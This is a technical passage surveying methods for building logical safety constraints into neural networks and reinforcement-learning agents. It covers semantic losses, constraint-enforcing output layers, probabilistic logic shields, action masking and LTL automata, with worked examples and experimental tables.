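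Always taking the most probable output doesn't solve the problem. Suppose at least one of a hundred valves must be closed, and the network independently gives each valve a probability of 0.9 of being open. The only forbidden output, with every valve open, has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the semantic loss is also about 0.00003. But each valve is more likely to be open than closed, so the forbidden output is also the most probable one.

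### Models that generate outputs step by step

The semantic loss requires independent outputs, but an *autoregressive* model, such as a language model, predicts each part of its output from the parts before it. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) points out that for these models, computing the probability of even a single variable is #P-hard. For example, the exact probability that the tenth token is a given word depends on every possible choice of the first nine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^42 such choices, and compiling the rule does not reduce this number.

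Their *pseudo-semantic loss* therefore evaluates the rule only in the neighbourhood of one sample. The program draws a complete output from the model, then changes one position at a time to each possible value and computes the model's probability for each changed output. From these probabilities it calculates how likely each value is at a position if the rest of the sample stays the same. It then treats the positions as independent and feeds the calculated probabilities into the circuit as usual.

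Suppose an autoregressive controller samples the output 101, which has probability 0.3. The outputs that differ from it in one switch are 001, 111 and 100, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The heater's local probability of being on is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the vent and 0.75 for the alarm. With these values, the circuit gives 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, so the loss is 0.80. The true Z could be between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on how the remaining probability of 0.3 is spread over the other four outputs.

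The method requires one model evaluation for each possible value at each position, so long outputs with large vocabularies take a lot of computation. It also covers only a small part of what the model might produce. For GPT-2, Ahmed and colleagues measured an average entropy of 35 bits for the local distribution, compared with 81 bits for the model itself.

The pseudo-semantic loss raised the share of correct solutions on Sudoku puzzles with ten missing entries from 22.4% to 28.2%. The team also used it to train the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to avoid a list of offensive words. They then generated 25 continuations for each of almost 100,000 prompts and used an automatic classifier to detect toxic text. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 34.1% for the original model and 14.1% after training on its own non-toxic text, an existing method.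 Adding the pseudo-semantic loss reduced this to 9.8%.

In the same tests, blocking the listed words during generation reduced the original model's share only from 34.1% to 27.9%. A rule about words can hold in every output and still fail to prevent most toxic text, because text can be toxic without containing a listed word.

### Building the rule into the output layer

A *Semantic Probabilistic Layer* (SPL), which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the independent output layer with the formula

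p(y | x) = q(y | f(x)) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a complete output, and f(x) is the set of features that the rest of the network computes from the input. The distribution q is a probabilistic circuit. A small additional network, the gating function, computes the circuit's probabilities and weights from f(x). The constraint circuit c has the value 1 for allowed outputs and 0 for all others. Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all outputs. The constraint can also depend on the input. In the 4 × 4 grid task, for instance, the path may use only the edges present in the current grid.

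If q treats the outputs as independent, the formula is the same conditioning as in the heater example. A richer q can represent correlations between outputs. Suppose a sensor reading could mean either a cold room, which calls for heating, or a fault, which calls for a shutdown. A mixture can weight the two cases equally. In the heating case, each of the three switches is on with probability 0.9. In the shutdown case, the heater and the vent are each on with probability 0.1 and the alarm with probability 0.5.

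The program runs the constraint circuit once for each case and gets 0.82 and 0.86, so Z is their average, 0.84. After conditioning, the outputs 111 and 000 have probabilities of 0.44 and 0.24. An independent layer with the same average probability for each switch has Z = 0.60, and after conditioning, the two outputs have probabilities of only 0.29 and 0.13. Both versions obey the rule, but the mixture preserves much more of what the network inferred from the sensor.

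#### Why the two circuits need a shared structure

To compute Z, the program multiplies q by c and adds up the result. As with two compiled rules, this is efficient if the circuits are *compatible*, meaning that whenever they split the same set of variables, they split it the same way. If c separates the vent from the other two switches but q separates the heater, the product does not break up into smaller problems.

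Engineers can make the circuits compatible by compiling the rule first and then building q on the same vtree. A mixture of independent distributions is even simpler, because each one can be split in any way and so is compatible with every constraint circuit. Computing the product takes time at most proportional to |q| · |c|, the two circuits' sizes multiplied together. For a q with 1,000 edges and a c with 100,000, the bound is on the order of 10^8 operations. Ahmed and colleagues describe this bound as loose, since the product is usually smaller in practice.

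#### Training and prediction

Training an SPL doesn't require a penalty. The network simply learns to give the correct output y* a high probability, and its loss is

−log p(y* | x) = −log q(y* | f(x)) + log Z(x).

Log Z has a minus sign in the semantic loss but a plus sign here. Training therefore doesn't push q to obey the rule, because the layer removes any probability that q gives to forbidden outputs. This lets training focus on the choice between allowed outputs, but engineers can't safely remove the layer afterwards to save time, because the unconstrained q might break the rule more often than an ordinary network would.

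The guarantee applies to complete outputs that the software samples or searches for in the product circuit. Rounding each variable's probability separately can violate the constraint. For example, if exactly one of three machines must run and each has a conditioned probability of 1/3, rounding would switch all three off.

The search for the most probable output is exact only if both circuits are deterministic. A mixture is not deterministic, because several of its components can produce the same output. Ahmed and colleagues use a faster approximation that takes the maximum at each sum. It may miss the most probable output, but the output it finds still obeys the rule.

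#### Using a single circuit

Multiplying the circuits and recomputing Z for every input can be wasteful. In the single-circuit version, the gating function instead puts weights on the OR gates of the constraint circuit. The weights at each gate sum to 1, so the probabilities of all allowed outputs also sum to 1 and Z is not needed. The result is a PSDD whose weights change with the input.

For the heater, the network supplies the probability of opening the vent, the probability of running the heater when the vent is open, and the probability of arming the alarm when the vent is shut. These three numbers can represent any distribution that gives each of the four allowed outputs a nonzero probability. Larger circuits can't represent every such distribution because many outputs share the same gates. To add flexibility, Ahmed and colleagues describe averaging several copies of the whole circuit,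 each with different weights, or replacing individual sums with several differently weighted versions. Neither change allows new outputs, but both make the search for the most probable output approximate. If the gating function has to supply too many weights, training slows and the version with two circuits is preferable.

### Validity and accuracy in experiments

The table compares the methods on the grid paths and sushi rankings. "Correct" means the complete output matches the right answer, and "valid" means it obeys the rule. The entropy method extends the semantic loss with a term that rewards the network for concentrating its probability on fewer allowed outputs.

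| Method | Paths: correct | Paths: valid | Rankings: correct | Rankings: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Semantic loss | 28.5% | 75.2% | 15.0% | 69.8% |
| Semantic loss with entropy term | 30.1% | 91.6% | 18.2% | 96.0% |
| SPL | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% | 100% |

A harder task uses terrain maps from the video game *Warcraft II*. The network receives an image of a map with 12 × 12 tiles and has to predict the route between opposite corners with the lowest total weight, without being given the weight of each type of terrain. About 10^10 of the 2^144 possible outputs are valid routes. One network is ResNet-18, a standard image network. The other is CNN-LSTM, which adds an autoregressive component that predicts the route step by step.

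| Method | Correct | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 with semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| CNN-LSTM | 62.0% | 76.6% |
| CNN-LSTM with pseudo-semantic loss | 66.0% | 79.0% |
| ResNet-18 with SPL | 78.2% | 100% |

The SPL raised the share of correct routes by 23 percentage points over the plain ResNet-18, so the guarantee did not reduce route accuracy. But the share of correct individual labels fell slightly, from 97.7% to 96.3%. When an SPL is wrong, it still predicts a complete route, which can differ from the correct one on many tiles. Ahmed and colleagues found that these routes had a total weight close to the minimum.

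The results also suggest that the SPL makes mistakes harder to detect, which is a drawback for safety. Almost every valid route from the plain network was correct. Only 1.9% of its outputs were valid but wrong, so checking them against the rule would have caught nearly all of its mistakes. With the SPL, 21.8% of outputs were valid but wrong, and no check against the rule can detect them. An operator who used invalid outputs as a warning sign would need another one, such as a low probability for the chosen output.

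Computing the probability of the correct routes took 14 seconds per batch. KLay, which appeared later, took less than two milliseconds per batch on a circuit for maps of this size. The two times are not directly comparable, because KLay didn't have to multiply that circuit by a mixture, but the gap suggests that better software could make the layer much faster.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the SPL on labels in a hierarchy, where, for example, anything labelled "cat" must also be labelled "animal". They used 12 datasets from genomics, medical imaging and other fields, with 56 to 499 labels each. The larger rules compiled within seconds into circuits of about 108 kilobytes. The researchers compared the SPL with HMCNN, an earlier layer that also guarantees consistent labels but works only for certain types of rule.

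The SPL predicted the complete set of labels correctly more often than HMCNN on 11 of the 12 datasets and about as often on the remaining one. For microscopic algae, it was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for HMCNN. On most of the genomics datasets, both were right less than 7% of the time. Since both layers always obey the hierarchy, the improvement can't come from the guarantee. A likely reason is that the SPL can learn which labels tend to occur together.

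### Other layers that guarantee a constraint

Compiled circuits work with variables that are true or false, but many safety limits concern quantities such as speed or position. *MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) handles such limits by writing the rule as a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. Each alternative has its own formula for converting the network's raw output into an allowed value.

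The rule "x is at least 2 or at most −2" has two alternatives, each with its own formula. The first is x = g(z) + 2 and the second is x = −g(−z) − 2, where z is the network's raw output and g is never negative. With g(z) = ln(1 + e^z), a raw output of 0 becomes 2.69 or −2.69. The network also learns how likely each alternative is. Every result obeys the rule by construction, but the number of alternatives can become enormous. Ahmed and colleagues note that the *Warcraft* rule would require billions.

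*DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) builds the guarantee into the network's weights, so the trained network needs no extra component at runtime. It enforces rules of the form "if the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition C". Ordinary training adjusts every layer except the last. A solver then chooses the last layer's weights so that the rule holds for every input within given ranges, while fitting the training data as well as it can.

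To do this, the solver needs the range of values that can reach the last layer. The method calculates a lower and an upper bound for each value, layer by layer. For example, if two inputs lie between 0 and 1, then twice the first minus the second lies between −1 and 2. These bounds can include combinations that no real input produces, so the solver may reject safe weights. The input ranges usually come from the training data, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside them. A runtime check would detect such inputs, but the system would then need a fallback. The solver also has to run repeatedly during training, which limits the types of rule the method can handle.

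The *probabilistic algebraic layer* (PAL) of Kurscheidt and colleagues is the closest continuous equivalent of an SPL. It accepts any AND, OR and NOT combination of linear inequalities, which is enough to describe a map with several obstacles. It uses the same formula as an SPL, except that Z is an integral over the allowed region. Kurscheidt and colleagues note that no circuit form with the necessary properties exists for such constraints, so they use polynomials for q, which can be integrated exactly over a region with flat sides.

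Most of the calculation takes place once, before training. Suppose a robot may be anywhere in the square from −1 to 1 in both directions, except in a triangular obstacle with corners at (−0.5, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Let q be the polynomial a + b·y₁², where y₁ is the robot's horizontal position and the network supplies a and b. The allowed area is 3.5, and the integral of y₁² over it is 1.3125, so

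Z = 3.5a + 1.3125b.

For each new input, the layer only inserts new values of a and b. The software calculates the fixed numbers by dividing the allowed region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and processing them in parallel on a GPU. As with circuits, the offline step can take too much computation, because the general problem is #P-hard and the computation grows with the number of dimensions and the complexity of the region.

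### Rules from ontologies

Engineers don't always have to write the rules themselves, because many fields already maintain *ontologies*, which define the field's concepts and the relations allowed between them. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari, 2026) compiles ontologies into SDDs. In its example, nothing can be both an artist and a record label, and only artists can influence other artists. The circuit has variables for the properties of two individuals and for the relations between them, so it can reject the statement that the label Dischord Records influenced the band The Smiths.

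The circuits were tested on artificial data from a random ontology with 10 concepts and 5 relations. A network had to classify two individuals and identify the relations between them from noisy measurements. For each of four types of noise, the table shows the share of outputs that were completely correct, followed by the share that were consistent with the ontology. DeepProbLog is an existing system that connects neural networks to logic programs.

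| Noise | Plain network | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all measurements | 13.4% / 29.1% | 13.2% / 99.3% | 3.0% / 100% | 21.9% / 100% |
| Different for each measurement | 30.6% / 30.7% | 30.6% / 98.5% | 5.1% / 99.8% | 50.0% / 100% |
| Wishart | 6.1% / 0.7% | 6.3% / 100% | 2.1% / 100% | 25.6% / 100% |
| Inverse Wishart | 16.4% / 13.3% | 14.8% / 99.8% | 2.1% / 99.8% | 29.1% / 100% |

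The semantic loss made almost all outputs consistent but barely increased the share that were correct, whereas the SPL improved both consistency and correctness. DeepProbLog's outputs were nearly always consistent but rarely correct. The plain network's consistency figures need some caution because, in the last two rows, more of its outputs are correct than consistent. This should be impossible, since the correct answers come from the circuit and obey the ontology. The two shares may have been calculated on different bases.

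In a second experiment, the program already had the class of each individual, and the network only had to predict the relations. The semantic loss now made almost no difference. With equal noise, 76.7% of outputs were consistent when the network was trained with it, compared with 77.1% for the plain network. The SPL again reached 100% and was correct more often than the plain network for three of the four types of noise. The layer guarantees consistency regardless of the task, but the effect of a penalty can evidently disappear when the task changes slightly.

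On large collections of facts, a GPU using the compiled ontology checked consistency almost a thousand times as fast as the established programs HermiT and Pellet, although those programs support more expressive ontologies. With fewer than 10,000 individuals, all the methods took less than a second. The main limitation is compilation, because the number of clauses grew exponentially with the size of the ontology. Lazzari and colleagues allowed ten minutes per compilation, and some ontologies with at most 25 concepts and 25 relations did not finish. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real data.

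*Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) extends compilation to a richer ontology language, for a finite set of known individuals. It also examines training data that fit several consistent answers. A network with independent outputs settles on one of them, as in the example with 000 and 111. A mixture can keep all of them as possibilities. In a test with images of handwritten digits, a mixture found the right probabilities when its components started from the circuit's list of consistent answers, but not when it learned them from scratch.

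## Filtering an agent's action at each step

An agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. In *reinforcement learning*, it learns its policy by trial and error from a reward at each step. A compiled rule can remove the forbidden actions at every step, including during training, when a partly trained policy would otherwise break the rule often. This is simple when there are only a few actions and the facts are known, because a program can check each action and rescale the probabilities of those that pass. It becomes harder when an action has so many parts that a program can't list all the allowed actions, or when the agent has to infer the facts from a camera or a noisy sensor.

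### Actions made of many parts

A dispatcher can distribute 32 interchangeable ambulances over 25 stations in about 4 × 10^15 ways. Allowing at most two ambulances per station leaves fewer than 10^12, which is still too many for a neural network to have a separate output for each.

*Knowledge Compilation for Constrained Combinatorial Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (Ling, Schuler and colleagues, 2023) uses a PSDD as the policy itself. It compiles each constraint into an SDD, multiplies the SDDs together, and uses a network to set the branch probabilities. This resembles the single-circuit output layer described above, except that the network learns from rewards instead of correct answers.

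In the smallest example, one ambulance must go to one of four stations, A, B, C or D. The circuit first selects or rejects A. If it rejects A, it selects or rejects B, and if it rejects B, it selects C or D. Suppose the network gives probability 0.7 to rejecting A, 0.2 to then rejecting B, and 0.4 to then selecting C. The probability of C is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.056. Stations A, B and D get 0.3, 0.56 and 0.084, so the four probabilities add up to 1. Every path through the circuit ends in an allowed action, so even an untrained network can't produce a forbidden one.

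The reward depends on the complete action, but the network controls only the branches, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates the long-term reward of complete actions. At each training step, the program draws some candidates from the current policy and others uniformly from the circuit. It then raises the probability of the branches that lead to the candidate with the highest estimate. The uniform draws let the agent explore unfamiliar actions without trying a forbidden one.

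Standard compilers produced extremely large SDDs for these allocation limits, so Ling and colleagues construct the circuits directly. Like the circuits for other counting rules, these only need to track a running total. The circuit for a limit on the total needs (m + 1)(nm − m) − 1 decision nodes for m units and n stations, which is 25,343 for 32 ambulances and 25 stations.

*FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) gives exact figures for a smaller problem. A bike-sharing company has to distribute 150 bikes over five stations, with between 1 and 35 bikes at each. Writing each number with six binary digits gives 30 variables and about a billion assignments, of which 23,751 are valid. The SDD representing them has 733 decision nodes. A computer could easily store a list of 23,751 allocations, but listing every valid allocation would fail for the ambulances.

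The bike example also shows that a network trained on a circuit's samples can lose the circuit's guarantee. Brahmanage and colleagues used the PSDD to generate all the valid allocations and trained a *normalizing flow* on them, a network that turns random numbers into actions and suits training methods that need continuous actions. Only 85.56% of the flow's outputs were valid, so the system still needed a solver to repair the rest. The flow could also reach only 82.35% of the valid allocations. Samples taken directly from the PSDD are always valid, and every valid allocation has some chance of appearing.

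Ling and colleagues tested their PSDD policy on the ambulance problem with six combinations of limits. One competing method solved a simplified problem with fractional ambulances and rounded the result, which broke the limits in all six cases. Another used an exact integer solver at each step. Neither this method nor the PSDD policy ever broke a limit, but in the hardest settings the solver method took about 40 hours for 10,000 training iterations, compared with about 8 for the PSDD policy. On an easier bike-sharing problem, all three methods obeyed the limits, and the PSDD policy earned the highest reward.

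### Routes and solvers

A route is also an action made of many parts, but a vehicle can choose it one road at a time. *Combining Propositional Logic Based Decision Diagrams with Decision Making in Urban Systems* (Ling, Chandak and Kumar, 2021) compiles the routes from a start to a destination into a PSDD, leaving out any that visit a junction twice. At each junction, the PSDD is used to compute the probability of each next road, given the roads already taken. A mask removes any road with zero probability, because no valid route continues that way, and the policy chooses among the rest. The compiled rule doesn't cover congestion between vehicles, which is discouraged through the reward.

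This test has to run at every step for every vehicle, and general PSDD software was too slow. The team wrote a faster method that only checks whether the probability is zero. In a speed test on a 10 × 10 grid, it took about 7 minutes, while the general software took more than four and a half days. To keep the circuits small on large maps, the team also divided the map into clusters, which excludes some valid routes.

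The mask made learning much easier. On a 10 × 10 map with obstacles and ten vehicles, an average of 8.8 vehicles failed to reach their destinations under an existing learning method, whereas with the mask all ten arrived.

When a rule has no small circuit, an optimisation solver can enforce it instead. In *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions* (Kong, Satish and colleagues, 2026), a network randomly generates a score for each part of the action, such as each road, and the solver returns the allowed action with the lowest total score. Kong and colleagues prove that with the right distribution of scores, this design can represent any policy over the allowed actions. It performed 20.6% better on average than earlier methods on a range of tasks. To save time, they train the critic on the scores instead of the actions, so the program calls the solver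 only once for each step the agent takes. But the agent still has to wait for that call, and the delay is unpredictable, as with any solver.

### Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

A *shield* is a component between a policy and its environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Traditional shields accept or reject each action, which requires a definite answer to questions such as whether there is an obstacle ahead, but a camera system may only give a probability, such as 0.8, that there is one.

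Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a probability. If π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a in situation s, the shielded policy is

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

Here P(safe|s,a) is the probability that the action is safe. P_π(safe|s) is the policy's overall probability of choosing a safe action, which is the sum of P(safe|s,a) · π(a|s) over all actions. Suppose a car can accelerate, brake or turn:

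| Action | Policy | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.104 |
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.563 |
| Turn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.333 |

The products add up to 0.48, so the unshielded policy acts safely 48% of the time. The shield raises this to 78%, but the car still accelerates in about a tenth of cases, even though accelerating is 90% likely to be unsafe. The shield assigns zero probability to an action only if that action is certain to be unsafe, so in general it doesn't enforce a hard constraint. If every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, the formula becomes ordinary conditioning.

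Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. The improvement equals the variance of the actions' safety probabilities under the original policy, divided by their mean. In the example, this is 0.146/0.48 = 0.30, the difference between 78% and 48%. If all three actions had a safety probability of 0.1, the variance would be zero and the shield would change nothing. The shield can only shift probability towards safer actions, so a system that may face situations where no action is likely to be safe also needs a fallback.

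To calculate the safety probabilities, they write the rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. In their driving example, there is an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. With many facts and rules, this calculation becomes weighted model counting, so ProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit. Neural networks supply new probabilities for the facts and actions at each step. The circuit's arithmetic is exact, but the accuracy of the result depends on those probabilities and on the assumption that the basic facts are independent.

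The circuit also helps with training. Traditional shielding trains the policy as if the shield had not affected which actions it took, which can prevent training from reaching the best safe policy. Yang and colleagues instead train the shielded policy directly, because the circuit lets them calculate how each network output affects π⁺. They also add the semantic loss as a penalty.

### Results with probabilistic shields

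The tests used three simple games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars and avoids stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the car must stay off the grass. The table shows the number of violations during training (lower is better), scaled separately for each game version. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, has no shield.

| Game | PPO | Rejecting shield, perfect sensors | Probabilistic shield, perfect sensors | Rejecting shield, noisy sensors | Probabilistic shield, noisy sensors |
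|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Both shields nearly eliminated violations in the first version of Stars, where the fires stay in place and every move has the intended effect. In the second version, moves have random effects that even perfect sensors can't detect in advance, so violations remained common. The moving fires in Pacman cause a similar problem.

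In Car Racing, the rejecting shield with perfect sensors led to more violations than no shield. The sensors detect nearby grass, but the rules don't account for the car's inertia. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent has to take some risks to learn how the car behaves, which a rejecting shield prevents. An exact filter can evidently make an agent less safe if its rules leave out an important part of the physics.

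The rejecting shield also has to round noisy sensor readings to yes or no. It would treat a 40% chance of fire as no fire, while the probabilistic shield would make a move toward the possible fire less likely. The sensors in these tests were more than 99% accurate, so the results don't show how well either shield would work with much less accurate ones.

Violations also depended on the weight of the penalty in the training objective. In the first version of Stars with noisy sensors, removing the penalty raised violations from 0.01 to 0.29, and multiplying its weight by five raised them to 0.50. The penalty therefore still needs a suitable weight, even with the shield's formula.

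### Shielding longer manoeuvres

These shields check one action at a time, but an action that is safe now can make a later violation unavoidable. Yang and colleagues extended the Pacman rules to cover more steps. Looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the circuit's size from 116 to 8,246. At four steps, the size reached 373,676 and one evaluation took 27 seconds. Judging by KLay's results, better software could evaluate a circuit of this size much faster, but the circuit would still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

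*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, November 2026) avoids building a circuit for many steps by having the agent choose between *options*, behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option is the probability that all its steps are safe, averaged over the ways it might unfold. The agent chooses using the same formula as before, with this probability in place of the one for a single action.

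A learned critic estimates the safety of each option. After every step, the program multiplies the circuit's safety probability for that step by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, and the product becomes the critic's new target. For example, if the step's safety probability is 0.95 and the critic's estimate for the rest is 0.9, the target is 0.855. If the option ends after the step, the target is 0.95. The circuit only has to evaluate one step at a time, but the probability for the whole option is now an estimate.

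Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On a map where the car sometimes repeats its previous move instead of making the selected one, the option-level shield caused 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the critic was trained alongside the policy, and 98% fewer when the critic was trained beforehand.

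On a larger map that requires a long detour, the agent with the one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the option-level shield learned to reach it, and those that also had a pretrained critic committed almost no violations. Both tests used correct rules, noise-free sensors and options supplied by the researchers, so the shield could perform worse in a real city.

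### Learning the facts from rule violations

Probabilistic logic shields need sensors that report the facts in the rules. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, February 2026) trains the agent to work out these facts itself. Its method, NSAM, also uses a PSDD, but the PSDD's variables describe the current situation instead of the action.

One test is Visual Sudoku, where the agent sees a picture of a board with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. A 5 × 5 board has 125 facts of the form "this cell contains this number" and 125 possible moves. A rule with 782 clauses describes which boards are legal. For example, a cell can't contain two numbers, and a row can't contain the same number twice. Each move also has a *precondition*. The agent can write a 3 in a cell only if no other cell in its row or column contains a 3.

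Han and colleagues compile the rule for legal boards into an SDD before training. At each step, the method then does the following:

1. A neural network reads the picture and supplies the probabilities on the circuit's branches, which gives a PSDD over the legal boards.
2. A program uses the circuit to find the most probable board.
3. It checks the precondition of every move against that board. Moves that pass get a 1 and the others a 0.
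4. It multiplies the policy's probabilities by this mask, rescales them and samples a move.

The network is trained without labels for the digits in the pictures. Its only feedback is whether the board has become illegal after each move. Training uses the PSDD to add up the probabilities of all boards on which the move would have been allowed, then raises this total if the move caused no violation and lowers it if it did. The policy is trained at the same time with PPO, using the masked probabilities.

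The clauses let the agent learn about several moves from one mistake. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues trained two agents on the same single forbidden move. PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for violations, made only that move less likely. NSAM also made three related moves less likely, because the preconditions implied that they were forbidden too.

The next table shows the share of training episodes with at least one violation, for the largest or last version of each task. The other tasks are ordinary Sudoku, placing ten queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and colouring a graph so that neighbouring points have different colours.

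| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PSDD over actions | Probabilistic logic shield | NSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Ten queens | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring, graph 4 | 100% | 100% | 85.4% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 88.5% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

Across all 16 tasks, NSAM's rate ranged from 0.1% to 6.1%. The two earlier circuit methods did much worse, but neither was tested under the conditions it was designed for. Ling and colleagues' PSDD policy controls how the parts of an action combine, and Yang and colleagues used accurate pretrained sensors with theirs.

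An episode counts as a violation if even one of its moves is forbidden, which helps explain why PPO's violation rate reached 100%. If an episode had 25 moves, each with the same independent chance of being forbidden, NSAM's 2.5% rate would correspond to about one forbidden move in a thousand.

NSAM also earned the highest reward on Visual Sudoku, but it scored only 0.8 on the 5 × 5 board, compared with 2.7 when the agent received the board as numbers instead of a picture. When Han and colleagues replaced the PSDD with an ordinary neural network, performance became highly unstable.

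### Why the hard mask let violations through

The mask gives probability zero to every move that fails its precondition on the board the program has inferred. Violations are still possible because that board may differ from the real one. The PSDD guarantees only that the inferred board is legal.

Suppose a 2 × 2 board has a 1 in the top-left corner, and the network misreads it as a 2. The circuit does not exclude this reading, because a board with a single 2 is legal. The mask then allows the agent to write a 1 in the top-right corner, which breaks the rule, and blocks the correct move, writing a 2 there.

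Such errors are most common at the start of training, when the network can't yet read the board. Han and colleagues observed more violations in this phase, then a rapid fall to nearly zero. The reward on Visual Sudoku still fluctuated slightly after that, which they attribute to digit images the agent had not seen before. The method also depends on some violations, because the network learns from them which moves are forbidden. Engineers would therefore want to train it in a simulator if a violation could cause real harm.

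Using only the most probable board also ignores how uncertain that choice is. Suppose the PSDD gives three boards probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a move is allowed only on the first. The mask doesn't reduce the move's probability, although the move is 60% likely to be forbidden. A probabilistic shield would multiply the move's probability by 0.4 before rescaling.

A more cautious mask could allow a move only if the boards on which it is legal have a total probability of at least, say, 0.99. The program already calculates this total during training. If the input picture is unclear, such a mask might block every move, so the agent would need a fallback. The mask would also let a forbidden move through if the network confidently misread a digit.

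## Rules that span many steps

A filter that checks each action separately can let an agent reach a situation where every action is forbidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which brought shields from the study of reactive systems to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

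Suppose the valve is closed and the level is 95 litres. If the controller opens the valve, the level could rise to at most 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. Closing the valve at that point would break the three-second rule, and leaving it open could raise the level to 101. A filter that looks only one second ahead would allow the controller to open the valve and then reject both of its options two seconds later. The valve can safely open at 93 litres or less, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99.

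### From a temporal rule to an automaton

Engineers can write such rules in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which adds operators for time to propositional logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so one part of the tank's rule reads

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

If the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must stay open for the two steps after that. This is a *safety* rule in the technical sense, which means that every violation has a *bad prefix*, a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can repair. "The tank must eventually be refilled" is not a safety rule, because the refill could still come after any finite sequence of steps.

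Every safety rule in LTL has a deterministic finite automaton (DFA) that accepts exactly the rule's bad prefixes. A DFA has finitely many states and reads one symbol per step, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. For the valve, the state only needs to record the current setting and whether zero, one or two seconds remain before the setting may change. That makes six states, plus one for a violation. A program monitoring the rule looks up one transition per step.

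A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same symbol, and it accepts a sequence if at least one path through it ends in an accepting state. This can make it much smaller than an equivalent deterministic automaton. For example, an NFA needs only k + 1 states to accept the sequences of a's and b's in which the k-th symbol from the end is a. It can stay in its first state for any number of symbols, leave it on any a, and then advance one state per symbol until it reaches the accepting state.

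A DFA for the same sequences needs 2^k states because it has to record the last k symbols. If two records differ at some position, adding the right number of symbols to both makes that position the k-th from the end. The DFA must then accept one sequence and reject the other, so the two records can't share a state. For k = 20, the NFA has 21 states and the DFA has 1,048,576. A rule that lets a machine start only if an inspection took place exactly 20 steps earlier causes the same growth.

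A monitor can avoid building the DFA by tracking all the states the NFA could be in. Planning ahead is harder because the right path through an NFA may depend on symbols that have not arrived yet. The standard methods for computing a shield therefore start from a DFA.

Translating an LTL formula into an NFA can cause exponential growth, and converting the NFA into a DFA can cause a second exponential increase. Suppose a door may open only for an n-bit code that an operator issued earlier. A formula can compare the codes bit by bit, so its length grows roughly with n². The DFA has to record which of the 2^n codes the operator has issued, so it needs a different state for each of the 2^(2^n) possible sets. There are 65,536 sets for 4-bit codes and about 1.8 × 10^19 for 6-bit codes.

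Many practical rules are far simpler. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), an agent plays the Atari game *Seaquest*, where a submarine rescues divers. Under the first rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board, must not run out of oxygen and must avoid being hit. The DFA for this rule has 5 states. The second rule requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its DFA needs 31 states to count the steps.

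### Computing the safe states backwards

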